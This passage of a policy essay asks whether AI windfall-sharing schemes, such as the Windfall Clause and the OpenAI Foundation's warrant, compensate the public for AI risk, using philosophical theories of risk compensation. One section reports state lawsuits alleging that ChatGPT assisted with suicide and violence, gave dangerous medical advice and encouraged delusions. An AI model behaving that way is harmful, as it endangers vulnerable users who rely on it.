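# Can Sharing AI Windfalls Compensate People for the Risks of AI?

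## Windfall-sharing schemes and the claim that they compensate for risk

In a windfall-sharing scheme, a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) promises to give the public part of its future profits if those profits turn out to be enormous. Researchers at the University of Oxford worked out the best-known version, the Windfall Clause, in 2019 and 2020. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has since adopted an arrangement with some of the same features.

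Most arguments for windfall-sharing schemes concern jobs and inequality. If machines end up doing most of the world's work, the owners of a few companies could collect much of the world's income, and sharing the profits would reduce that inequality. Another argument is that the schemes could compensate people for risk. Many people who study advanced AI think it could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Everyone alive bears that risk and almost nobody agreed to it, so perhaps the developers owe everyone something, and a share of the profits seems a natural way to pay. Whether the schemes really compensate people for the risk depends on what they promise and when the money arrives.

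### How the Windfall Clause works

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, use "windfall" for profits so large that a firm could earn them only through an economically transformative advance in AI. They propose that, before any single firm has a serious prospect of a windfall, AI firms bind themselves to donate a large part of any they earn for the benefit of humanity. A firm gives up little by promising money it will probably never earn, but it has every reason to refuse once it expects to earn that money. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in the full-length report of the same name, add that people bargain better over such commitments while economic conditions are calm than after a few have become much richer and the rest resent it.

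The Clause is a voluntary contract between a firm and a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the common good. O'Keefe and colleagues think firms might sign to win goodwill, to attract researchers who prefer a responsible employer, or to make governments less inclined to tax them heavily or seize their assets. Legislators could instead compel sharing, as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would.

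The amount the firm owes each year depends on its pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The authors chose a share rather than a dollar figure because a profit that is huge today could be modest in an economy several times larger. They suggest counting a profit as a windfall once it reaches roughly 1 per cent of gross world product. World output now exceeds $100 trillion a year, so a company would need a profit of more than $1 trillion in a year to reach that threshold. In 2020 the authors could find no company that had ever reached 1 per cent. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06 per cent of gross world product, and only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had passed 0.1 per cent.

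The payments rise in steps, as income tax does, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. The paper's rates of 0, 1, 20 and 50 per cent are an illustration, not a firm proposal. Its worked example is a company that earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on profit in this bracket | Profit in this bracket, in the example | Payment due |
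|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | none | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

So the company pays $488.12 billion for that year, a little under 10 per cent of its profit, and keeps just over $4.5 trillion. An equal split among ten billion people would give each about $49. The payment grows quickly at higher profits because the 50 per cent rate starts to apply. A company whose profit came to 20 per cent of the same world economy would owe about $18 trillion, or about $1,800 per person.

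Two features of the rates are meant to help hold a firm to its promise. Each extra dollar of profit leaves the firm better off, so it has no reason to hold its profits down. The firm also pays 1 per cent on profits that fall just short of a windfall, partly because a record of small payments would make it harder to argue later in court that it never meant to be bound. But a firm whose profits are below 0.1 per cent of gross world product owes nothing, and the authors acknowledge that the Clause produces little or no money without a windfall.

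### The argument from risk

O'Keefe and colleagues give four reasons for the Clause. AI could leave very many people unable to find work through no fault of their own. It could concentrate wealth, and with it political power, in the hands of a few shareholders. The change could come fast enough to destabilize institutions, and giving people money would reduce the instability. Lastly, a firm that signed would strengthen the norm of developing AI for everyone's benefit. They describe the payments to someone who loses her job as a sort of "unemployability insurance", but concede in a footnote that AI might also cause unemployment and turmoil without producing a windfall. The Clause would then pay her nothing, and they allow that the cases where it does help might be a small share of the total.

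The 2019 paper mentions the danger of AI only once, in its conclusion, where O'Keefe and colleagues call extreme concentration of profits undesirable partly because "humanity at large will have borne the risk of innovations along the way". They support their rates by comparing them with charity and tax: 1 per cent is roughly what a typical large American company already gives away, and 20 per cent is slightly below the usual rate of corporation tax. They did not derive the rates from an estimate of the danger.

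The argument itself is in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016). (Dafoe and Flynn also worked on the Windfall Clause.) The paper is about superintelligence, meaning general AI that greatly outstrips human abilities. It asks which policies people should favour more strongly than usual, whatever their values, if superintelligence is coming. It does not defend a particular theory of justice.

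Their argument about risk starts from the premise that the arrival of such machines would carry some chance of destroying humanity. Everybody would face that risk, including people who take no part in the project and never consented to it. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but still shares the danger. They argue that fairness therefore requires that she also receive "some commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well". Anyone who gives weight to fairness should then want AI development to include a reasonable degree of compensation or benefit-sharing for everybody it exposes to risk, which means at least every human alive at the time of the dangerous transition. They do not specify how much would be commensurate.

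The girl's exposure is what economists call an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people outside it. Bostrom and colleagues think policymakers often overlook externalities that take the form of risk, in AI and elsewhere, and they generalise the girl's case into a Risk Compensation Principle. Under this principle, people who make policy for the public good should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by someone else's activity. The compensation is for "probabilistic harm", the chance of being hurt, so people who are never hurt have a claim too.

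They argue that the principle applies with special force where full compensation after the event is impossible or will not come, for example because the victim is dead or the party at fault has neither the money nor the insurance to pay. This emphasis makes sense because the ordinary legal remedy for careless injury is to make the injurer pay afterwards, and a large AI disaster could both kill the victims and bankrupt the injurer. If nobody can make good the harm later, paying people for their exposure to the risk may be the only option.

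They warn that charging innovators for the risks their experiments and inventions impose on strangers, without crediting them for the benefits strangers receive without paying, could produce worse incentives than ignoring both. This is a fair point about how much to charge a developer, but it does not undermine the girl's claim to some compensation.

The same paper also makes a separate argument for sharing, and readers can easily confuse the two. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence or where, and for most people an extra dollar matters less the richer they are. Nearly everyone therefore has reason to agree now on an "insurance-like scheme" that spreads some of the gains. The scheme insures people against ending up poor in a world that AI has made rich. Its money comes from the gains, so it would have nothing to pay out if AI ruined the world.

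### A commitment already in force

The nearest thing to a windfall commitment at a leading AI company is a warrant held by the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. For some years the subsidiary capped its investors' earnings, and any profit above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. OpenAI ended this arrangement in a restructuring completed on 28 October 2025, as the comparison of old and new terms in Not For Private Gain's *November update* shows. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares and the warrant instead.

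According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time of the 2025 restructuring, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The Foundation also has a warrant, a contractual right to obtain shares later. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation receives "significant additional equity", and the amount increases the further the price is above that level. The warrant would therefore start to provide shares if OpenAI is worth roughly $5 trillion in 2040, or rather more if it issues new shares in the meantime.

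It is unclear how much the warrant will pay. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported at the time that OpenAI had not disclosed the number of shares, and Not For Private Gain listed the warrant's value as unspecified. In December 2026, the New York Times reported on the Foundation's tax filing. According to the passages in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. Those rights are presumably the warrant, but its value in 2025 is a poor guide to how many shares the Foundation would receive in 2040.

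The warrant resembles a windfall share, which is a payment to the public that falls due only if a firm earns a windfall. The warrant's trigger is easier to reach, since a company worth $5 trillion would normally earn far less than $1 trillion a year. It also pays a foundation rather than paying the public directly. The Foundation chooses its own causes, including disease research and reducing the harms of AI, so the girl in Azerbaijan could not demand compensation from it. According to Slashdot, its grants for 2025 total about $41 million.

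In his announcement *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor, chair of OpenAI's board, points out that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth. But a disaster that ruined OpenAI would make the Foundation's ordinary shares collapse in value and leave the warrant worthless, just when the Foundation had most reason to spend.

Others have considered paying individuals. O'Keefe and colleagues end their report by sketching three systems for distributing the money, one of which they named the Windfall Trust. A nonprofit has since taken the same name and works on ways to share AI wealth with ordinary people around the world. Its plan covers how to distribute the money, which firms or governments would still have to supply.

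### Outcomes, and judging before or after the event

An everyday case shows what is odd about all these arrangements. Ana lends her car, worth $8,000, to a friend who wants to sell furniture at a market in the next town. He has no savings or insurance, but he promises her $100 if the furniture sells. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that he sells it and drives home, a 9 per cent chance that nobody buys it and he drives home anyway, and a 1 per cent chance that he crashes on the way there and destroys both the car and the furniture. Each of these is an outcome, or what economists call a "state of the world", meaning one complete way things could turn out, including who gets hurt and who has money.

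Judging the deal ex ante means looking at Ana's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. She has a 90 per cent chance of receiving $100, worth $90 on average, and a 1 per cent chance of losing $8,000, which costs her $80 on average, so she gains $10 on average. Judging it ex post means looking at how she actually ends up. After a crash, she is $8,000 poorer and has received nothing. Her friend owes her for the car but cannot pay. Lawyers call him judgment-proof because he has no means to pay damages, so the prospect of owing them does not deter him.

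He could have offered her other terms. Cash before he set off, hers to keep whatever happened, would have been an upfront payment. A policy that replaced the car after a crash would have been an insurance-like payment, one that falls due only if harm occurs and goes to the person harmed. The cash and the promised $100 are both compensation for risk, a benefit Ana gets for having faced a chance of loss. Only the replacement car is compensation for harm, because only it makes up for something she actually lost. (Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the first kind deserves the name at all.)

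The legal case for the Windfall Clause depends on the ex ante view. American company directors must act in the company's interest, and giving away half a trillion dollars a year seems to conflict with that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts judge a business decision by its prospects when the directors made it. They compare the Clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year an early valuation put the company at only $100 million. Zuckerberg later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. In hindsight that is far too much pay, but the grant was reasonable when Facebook made it.

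They put a number on the Clause in the same spirit. Give a firm a 1 per cent chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards, discount the future at about 10 per cent a year, and the expected cost today is $649 million. That is only about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave away in 2015. (A flat 10 per cent actually gives something nearer $1 billion, which hardly affects the legal point.)

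The promise's expected cost to the firm equals its expected value to the public, if both discount the future at the same rate. Spread over eight billion people, $649 million is about eight cents each. The true figure could be a good deal higher, because people may discount less steeply than a software company does and several firms might sign. Still, before anyone knows whether a windfall will come, a promise cannot be both very cheap for the firm and very valuable to the people it is meant to repay.

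Even a larger promise would not solve another problem, which is that the payment and the harm tend to fall in different outcomes. A firm owes a windfall share only after it has earned a windfall, which mostly means that its AI worked, the economy still functions and people are alive to collect. In the outcomes with the worst harms, the profits are gone, and possibly the people too. The girl in Azerbaijan would receive money if AI development went well and the danger never reached her, but nothing if it killed her or destroyed her family's livelihood along with the developer's business. Yet much of the argument for the Risk Compensation Principle rests on cases in which the victims are dead or the culprits cannot pay, and a windfall share does not pay in those cases either. The mismatch is not total, since a firm could earn a windfall from the very products that put millions out of work, and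 it would then have money to share with the people it had harmed.

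## Who is harmed and who is paid in each outcome

Identifying the victims, who has money, and what a scheme pays in each outcome shows how far its payments fail to reach the people harmed. Most outcomes fall into four cases, depending on whether AI harms many people or few and whether any firm earns a windfall. Extinction is a separate case because nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

| Outcome | Victims | Who has money | What a windfall share pays |
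|---|---|---|---|
| Success with few victims | A small number of people hurt along the way | The winning developer and its shareholders; many others are better off too | The full amount, nearly all of it to people who suffered no harm |
| Success with many victims | Workers whose skills have lost their value, and the towns and countries that lived off their wages | The winning developer and its shareholders | The full amount, to victims and everyone else |
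| Survivable disaster without a windfall | Very many people, who have lost relatives, health, savings or work | Governments, insurers and undamaged businesses, but perhaps not the developer | Nothing, or very little |
| Commercial failure without disaster | The developer's investors and staff, and a few users | Roughly whoever had it before | Nothing |
| Extinction | Everyone | Nobody | Nothing |

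A survivable disaster is an outcome in which AI causes very large losses but leaves many victims alive to collect compensation. The table contains no probabilities. It is best to fill it in before debating them, because people who strongly disagree about the chance of extinction can still agree that a windfall share pays nothing if it happens.

Each line has to describe a complete outcome. "AI puts 500 million people out of work" is incomplete because it leaves open whether any firm has earned a windfall, and the workers' payments depend on that. The Windfall Clause applies its brackets to each firm separately, and O'Keefe and colleagues allow that AI might produce many monopolies, each in its own industry, instead of one giant. Suppose AI profits come to 9 per cent of gross world product. If one firm earns all of it, it owes about 1.6 per cent of gross world product at the illustrative rates.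 If ten firms earn 0.9 per cent each, none of them reaches the windfall threshold, and together they owe 0.08 per cent, about a twentieth as much. The same people may have lost their jobs in both cases, but in the second they belong on the line for a survivable disaster without a windfall, even though total AI profits are the same.

Harm without a windfall is common outside AI. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) describes a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, England, which it traces to badly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not seek damages because nobody could show that a particular party had been negligent. Governments paid to slaughter the animals, farmers lost business, and shoppers paid more for food. A promise to share any windfall from the research would not have helped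 the farmers.

A developer that runs dangerous experiments for five years and then goes bankrupt has exposed the world to as much risk in those years as an equally reckless rival that ends up rich. If people are owed compensation for that risk, both developers owe it, but under a windfall-sharing scheme only the rich one pays.

### Insurance against losing out in a success

A windfall share is most useful when AI succeeds and leaves many people worse off. O'Keefe and colleagues had this case in mind when they wrote of "unemployability insurance". Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways it could happen. Wealth could become more concentrated, in the extreme case until one person or company owns everything. Or people's ranking by wealth could change so much that being well off today no longer helps to predict who will be well off afterwards. They claim only that extreme versions of these outcomes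 are more likely with advanced AI than without it, not that either outcome is likely.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that owning a wide range of assets, which is how investors usually protect themselves against this sort of upheaval, might not work here. Some of the companies that matter may be private or secretive, with no shares for outsiders to buy, and by the time everyone can see which assets are rising, much of the gain may already have happened. Most people also have little to invest. A windfall share gives them a claim on the winner's profits without their having to pick the winner or pay for the claim.

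A simple example shows the case for agreeing to this in advance. Suppose one of ten people will earn $1 million a year and the other nine will earn $10,000, but nobody knows who will earn the most. They agree that the winner will give each of the others $10,000. Each person has a one-in-ten chance of paying $90,000 and a nine-in-ten chance of receiving $10,000, so the agreement doesn't change anyone's expected income. It takes 9 per cent of the winner's income and doubles everyone else's. Almost anyone would sign it if they didn't yet know the result.

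Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives and otherwise control none. The Clause does not address this preference, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it shares the profits of advanced AI but not control over the AI.

Sharing AI windfalls globally has an advantage over ordinary taxation for people outside rich countries. O'Keefe and colleagues note that poor countries have industrialised by making things with cheap labour, and that AI could close off this route. A garment worker in Dhaka who loses her job to a machine developed in California could receive a share of a global windfall, but she has no claim on American tax revenue, since governments spend mainly on their own citizens.

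A windfall share is poor insurance, though, because it pays out when AI companies make very large profits but not when an AI disaster harms everyone, including those companies.

### Wrong outcome, wrong firm, wrong time, wrong people

A payment can miss the victims because it is made in the wrong outcome, by the wrong firm, at the wrong time or to the wrong people. These mismatches have different remedies, and one of them has no remedy within a windfall scheme.

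Windfall sharing doesn't pay out in the outcome where victims need compensation. A survivable disaster would produce no windfall, so its victims would get nothing even if a designer raised the top rate from 50 per cent to 90.

OpenAI in late 2026 is a mild example of alleged harm without profit. On 14 October the attorneys general of eight states sued the company in separate state courts. Florida had already sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They say ChatGPT assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. Private plaintiffs have filed more than a dozen other suits. California sued in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could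 endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). These are still allegations. OpenAI said of the eight suits that no system can be perfect, but that it has built protections for young users that many other AI products lack (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

OpenAI is losing money. In the quarter that ended two weeks before the eight states sued, its revenue was $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). If OpenAI had signed the Windfall Clause, it would owe nothing. Its revenue is running at roughly $50 billion a year, or about 0.05 per cent of gross world product, so it would be in the zero bracket even if it had no costs.

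Plaintiffs who win can still collect damages from a company that is losing money, because it may hold a great deal of its investors' cash. A windfall share comes only out of profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a variant that depends on a company's stock market value instead, and they note that it might oblige a firm to pay in a year without profits. That would help where investors expect large profits later, but not after a disaster that had destroyed the company's value.

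The firm that earns a windfall might not be the one that caused the harm. Dina puts Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter at about $17 billion. Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Suppose Anthropic earns a windfall and OpenAI never does. If only OpenAI had promised to share its windfall, people harmed by ChatGPT would receive nothing. If Anthropic had made the promise, it would in effect be paying for injuries caused by a competitor.

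Getting every developer to sign would remedy this mismatch. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, borrow a device called an assurance contract, under which a winner has to pay only if all its competitors have also signed. No firm then risks being the only one bound, and once all have signed, the public is owed payment whichever firm wins. Victims also don't have to prove which company's system hurt them. The drawback is that a careful winner pays for damage done by a careless loser, which pays nothing.

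Payments may also come too late. In the worked example from O'Keefe and colleagues, the windfall arrives in 2060. Someone who lost her livelihood in 2035 at 40 would be 65 before she received anything. At the 10 per cent discount rate they use for a firm, a dollar due in 25 years is worth about nine cents today. They describe the delay as an attraction for firms, because a company that signs gains goodwill immediately and pays later, if ever. The public, however, bears the risk from the start.

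O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the public also benefits early, because people who know they will share in a windfall have less reason to worry about one, even if it never comes. The argument has some merit, but the reassurance extends only to outcomes in which the scheme pays, so it should not comfort anyone worried about a disaster. It also provides no income to the worker who lost her job in 2035. A bank might lend her money against a certain payment in 2060, but it is unlikely to lend against a 1 per cent chance of one.

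Lastly, the money may go to the wrong people. In the same example, the $488 billion payment came to about $49 each for ten billion people. If 500 million of them had lost their work to AI, those workers would get 5 per cent of the money, about $24 billion, under equal shares. The other 95 per cent would go to people who had kept their jobs or never had one. Dividing all of it among the displaced workers would give them about $976 each.

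O'Keefe and colleagues consider equal payments per person, larger or faster payments to poorer countries, and spending aimed at the harms of AI, but they don't choose among them. Targeted payments are clearly better for a worker with a large loss. However, someone would have to decide, for half a billion people in many countries, who lost a job to AI and who lost one to a bad manager or a recession. Targeting also leaves less money to compensate people for risk. Everyone faced the risk of extinction, so equal shares are a natural way to compensate for it. Moving money to the people who suffered most reduces the payments to those who faced the same danger but escaped it, so a program meant to compensate for both risk and harm needs money for each.

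### Whether windfalls and harms go together

O'Keefe and colleagues say the Clause tries to make a developer pay for some of the harm its work does to the public. They hope this will reduce the harm and compensate the people who suffer it.

In an online discussion in 2020, a commenter called Larks, who had worked as an equity analyst, objected that being very profitable is not a negative externality. A carbon tax reduces emissions because it taxes emissions directly. Larks thought a charge on profits was a poor way to reduce the harm that AI does to strangers, because profits are not that harm. One can add that two firms with equal profits would pay the same under the Clause even if one had been careful and the other reckless.

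O'Keefe replied that windfalls and harms are probably correlated, because AI powerful enough to earn a windfall very likely brings many dangers, from malicious use to extinction. O'Keefe compared the Clause to a petrol tax that pays for road repairs, which is a decent policy even though it doesn't measure the wear each car causes, because people who burn more petrol generally wear the roads more. O'Keefe also argued that huge profits are themselves a harm if they increase inequality, but conceded that it would be better to charge for the harms of AI directly, for instance through the insurance that Farquhar and colleagues proposed. Under their proposal, a laboratory doing dangerous research would have to buy cover for the damage it might cause, so a more dangerous project would cost more.

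The petrol comparison fits a success with many victims very well, because the sales that put people out of work also produce the profits, and a firm whose products replace more workers will usually earn more. It fits commercial failure tolerably, since there is little harm and no payment, although nobody is compensated for the risk. In a success with few victims, the firm pays heavily for harm it mostly did not cause. This is a flaw in a charge for harm, although a firm with a trillion dollars in profit can afford the payment without great hardship.

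The comparison with petrol tax fails for the survivable disaster and for extinction, the outcomes with most of the harm. Motorists pay the tax when they buy fuel, before they wear down the road, but developers pay a windfall share only if AI turns out well. A developer who caused a disaster would owe nothing.

Bova and colleagues model O'Keefe's assumption that windfalls come with danger. They start from a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which firms race to build transformative AI. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The winner's level, *s*, is the probability that no disaster happens. If there is no disaster, the winner earns a prize worth 1 and gives away a fraction τ of it. If there is a disaster, every firm gets zero. As O'Keefe assumed, no firm can win a windfall without risking disaster, but if the disaster happens, there is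 no windfall to share.

The public can therefore expect to receive τ × *s*. If the winner has promised 20 per cent and its safety level is 0.9, the expected payment is 0.18. If it cuts its safety level to 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 10 per cent to 50 per cent and the expected payment falls to 0.10. The danger is then five times as great but the expected payment is little more than half as large, whereas a payment meant to compensate for risk should rise with the risk.

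The table assumes that no company earns a windfall after a disaster, and windfall sharing looks better if that assumption is false. Bova and colleagues think it could hold even for a disaster from which society recovers, such as widespread damage to critical infrastructure, if governments responded by banning the technology altogether. Without a ban, a rival that had nothing to do with the disaster might carry on and earn a windfall, which could be shared with the survivors. Anyone designing a scheme should add that outcome to the table and decide whether the rival's contract would require it to give them any of the money.

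Much of the disagreement between O'Keefe and Larks disappears once the correlation between windfalls and harm across companies is distinguished from the correlation across one company's possible outcomes. A company that sells a spelling checker has no prospect of a windfall and could hardly cause a catastrophe. A company trying to build superintelligence has, say, a 20 per cent chance of a windfall and a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The second company has the larger expected payment, so O'Keefe is right that a windfall share falls mainly on the firms that create the danger. But for that company the windfall and the disaster are separate outcomes, so if the disaster happens, there is no windfall to compensate the people harmed.

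## Deciding what counts as compensation for a risk

The usual definition of full compensation comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Something fully compensates a person for a loss if "it makes him no worse off than he otherwise would have been". If Y does something to X and pays her, X must be at least as well off as she would have been if Y had neither acted nor paid.

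Nozick's definition works well for a broken window but is ambiguous for a risk, because the deal can be judged by the odds or by the outcome. Ana lent her car for a promised $100. Given the odds of a crash, the deal left her no worse off, but an actual crash would leave her $8,000 worse off. Whether a windfall share can count as compensation depends largely on which way we judge it.

### A debt for the risk itself

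McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that prospects are what matter. He holds that we each have a right that others not impose risks of harm on us (the Risk Thesis), and that anyone who infringes a right owes compensation, other things being equal (the Compensation Idea). Together these imply that someone who endangers you owes you compensation even if you escape unhurt.

Such a right seems to forbid driving and cooking with gas. McCarthy replies that it is sometimes permissible to override a right. Suppose you are on holiday and I need a little of a drug you own to save my life. I may take it, because the good it does far outweighs your loss, but I still owe you for it. Likewise, someone may be permitted to impose a risk because it does enough good, and still owe compensation to the people exposed to it. So on this theory, people could claim compensation from an AI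 developer without having to show that it should have stopped its work.

McCarthy assumes that whether an act is permissible depends on its expected consequences, whatever actually happens. For someone who is neutral about risk, a one-in-ten risk of losing $100 is therefore as bad as a certain loss of $10. A person who costs you $10 for certain owes you $10, so a person who imposes the risk owes you something of equal value. Readers who think actual results matter will reject the assumption, and McCarthy admits there is a lot to be said for their view.

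He also thinks that very small risks can add up. If it would be wrong to dump a chemical in a pond and expose one neighbour to a one-in-100,000 risk of death, it would also be wrong, for the same benefit, to pour it into a river and expose a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each. By this reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse itself by saying that it adds little danger for any one person.

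McCarthy recognises only the right against risk, and he treats certain harm as a risk with a probability of one. On his view, an injured person cannot collect once for the risk and again for the injury, because imposing a risk creates a single debt, which people can pay in several ways.

### Four ways to pay

In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta describe four rules for paying compensation, three from McCarthy and one of their own.

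Under the Direct Payment rule, the person who imposes a risk pays its expected cost, which is $10 for a one-in-ten risk of losing $100. The payment is upfront if it arrives before anyone knows the outcome.

The Natural Lottery rule requires payment only if the harm occurs, and then it requires full compensation, $100 in the example. This works like insurance and resembles what courts already do in negligence cases. McCarthy argues that people who escape harm and receive nothing have still been compensated, odd as that sounds, because they had a guarantee that someone would make good any loss, so they could not end up worse off.

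The Risk Proportionality rule suits harms with several possible causes. Suppose a careless firm exposes a town to a chemical that raises each resident's chance of cancer from 10 to 15 per cent. The firm has probably caused a third of the cancers in the town, but no patient can show that it caused hers, so an ordinary claim would probably fail. Under Risk Proportionality, the firm would pay every patient a third of full compensation. The rule could also apply to damage from AI that nobody can trace to one developer.

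Handfield and Pisciotta's own Hybrid rule charges people for the risks they impose but gives the money to whoever suffers harm. In their example, each of ten drivers imposes on each of the others a 5 per cent risk of an injury that would cost $200 to put right. Each driver is liable for nine payments of $10, which fall due only if someone is injured, and an injured driver receives the full $200. Drivers who impose the same risks have the same liability, whether or not they injure anyone. Together the ten are liable for up to $900, which would cover the average of four and a half injuries but not injuries to all ten at once. A pool funded by AI developers could also run short after a large disaster.

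McCarthy thinks the Natural Lottery is usually the best rule because it is the easiest to follow. For a one-in-10,000 risk, Direct Payment requires payments about 10,000 times as often as the Natural Lottery does. It also requires people to know who endangered whom and how large the danger was. Under the Natural Lottery, they only need to know who suffered harm and who caused it. That would be a great advantage with AI, since experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe.

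Some legal philosophers doubt that imposing a risk can by itself make someone owe compensation. Stephen Perry considers a person who plays Russian roulette on someone else with a gun that does not fire. If physics had already determined that outcome, the objective chance of harm was zero. Handfield and Pisciotta reply that a risk need not itself be a harm to be a wrong, and that the relevant probability is the one a reasonable person would have estimated from the evidence at the time. On their view, a developer could owe people compensation for a danger even if later research showed that it had never existed.

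### A lottery that pays the wrong people

A windfall share reverses the Natural Lottery, which pays the people who are harmed. A windfall share mostly pays people who were not harmed, because a windfall usually means that no disaster happened. In the example of a one-in-ten risk of losing $100, the reversed rule would pay nothing after a loss and $11.11 if there was no loss. A nine-in-ten chance of $11.11 is worth $10 on average, which offsets the expected loss of $10.

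| Rule | Result if the loss happens (1 in 10) | Result if it does not (9 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | −$100 | $0 | −$10 |
| Direct Payment | −$90 | +$10 | $0 |
| Natural Lottery | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Reversed lottery | −$100 | +$11.11 | $0 |

McCarthy's test is whether the benefit makes people "prospectively as well off" as they would have been without the risk or the benefit. The reversed lottery passes this test for anyone neutral about risk, so under his theory a large enough windfall share can count as full compensation. The developer with a 20 per cent chance of a windfall and a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster would have to promise each person a share worth at least a quarter of what she would lose in the disaster.

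However, the reversed lottery lacks the advantages that made McCarthy favour the Natural Lottery. Under the Natural Lottery, people are no worse off whatever happens, so it works however much they dislike risk, and nobody has to estimate a probability. The right size for a windfall share, by contrast, depends on the chance of disaster, the chance of a windfall and how much people dislike risk.

McCarthy says that each rule fully compensates people only if whoever imposes the risk is guaranteed to pay. That test could favour a windfall share over a promise of damages from a developer that a disaster would leave bankrupt. The developer could not guarantee to pay the damages, but it would have the money to share a windfall if it earned one. However, a windfall share does nothing for the survivors of a disaster, and a standard of compensation probably should not overlook them.

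### The case for judging by prospects

Much of the recent argument about this takes place within contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and they may not add their objections together. It would be wrong to kill Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because his objection to dying is stronger than any one person's objection to the discomfort. The theory suits the case of the girl in Azerbaijan because, under it, the possible gains to billions of others do not weaken her objection to AI development.

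Contractualists disagree about when to weigh people's objections to a policy. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) defines the ex ante version as the view that we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, where each person's claim depends on the policy's expected value for them beforehand. Rüger prefers the ex post version, in which people's objections depend on how they will end up, even if nobody yet knows who those people are.

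The main argument for the ex ante version is that ordinary life would be impossible without it. Almost everything people do could kill someone, and a death outweighs any convenience. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried 2012) concludes that moral principles that never add up people's claims would rule out all action if they covered everyday risks. Fried criticizes contractualism as a whole, but ex ante contractualists think they can avoid this result by discounting each harm by its improbability.

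*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) describes a case from Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to make only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of being unharmed and otherwise fails, so about 1,000 children will die. Frick thinks we should choose the second because it gives every child better prospects. An ex post contractualist seems bound to choose the first, since a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one left with a paralysed leg.

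Frick then imagines a girl called Clara, who faces the same choice for herself alone. Choosing the second vaccine would make sense for her, and if it failed she would have no complaint about the choice. Frick asks why one of the million children should have a complaint when the same gamble was just as good for that child.

Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's landmine case supports the other side. One hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains a mine, and one of them is certain to step on it. You could clear the mine, but you would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. If each labourer must discount the injury to 1 per cent of its weight, your pneumonia outweighs each labourer's objection and you may leave the mine there. Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is plainly wrong, because we know that someone will be hurt, and it is morally irrelevant that we don't know who.

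Another problem, which Scanlon raised, is that a rule that picked a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects beforehand. Frick answers that every stage of a policy must be justifiable to each person when it is carried out, and nobody could justify the experiments to an unwilling subject. Under the same test, a developer that learned its next product would ruin a particular group of people would have to justify the product to them at that point, and a promise made years earlier to share its windfall would not be enough.

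The vaccine case is probably the best philosophical support for windfall sharing. The gamble seems fair because each child who faces the danger also stands to gain. Without sharing, AI development exposes some people to danger while giving them little to gain. A generous windfall share would give each of them something to gain, and AI development would look more like the second vaccine for anyone whose prospects had improved overall.

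### Jeb and the fifty cents

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) argues that judging compensation by prospects leads to callous results. Endörfer borrows a case from Rahul Kumar, an ex ante contractualist. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, lives under a busy flight path and loses his left arm when a piece falls off an aeroplane. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten of them will be hit.

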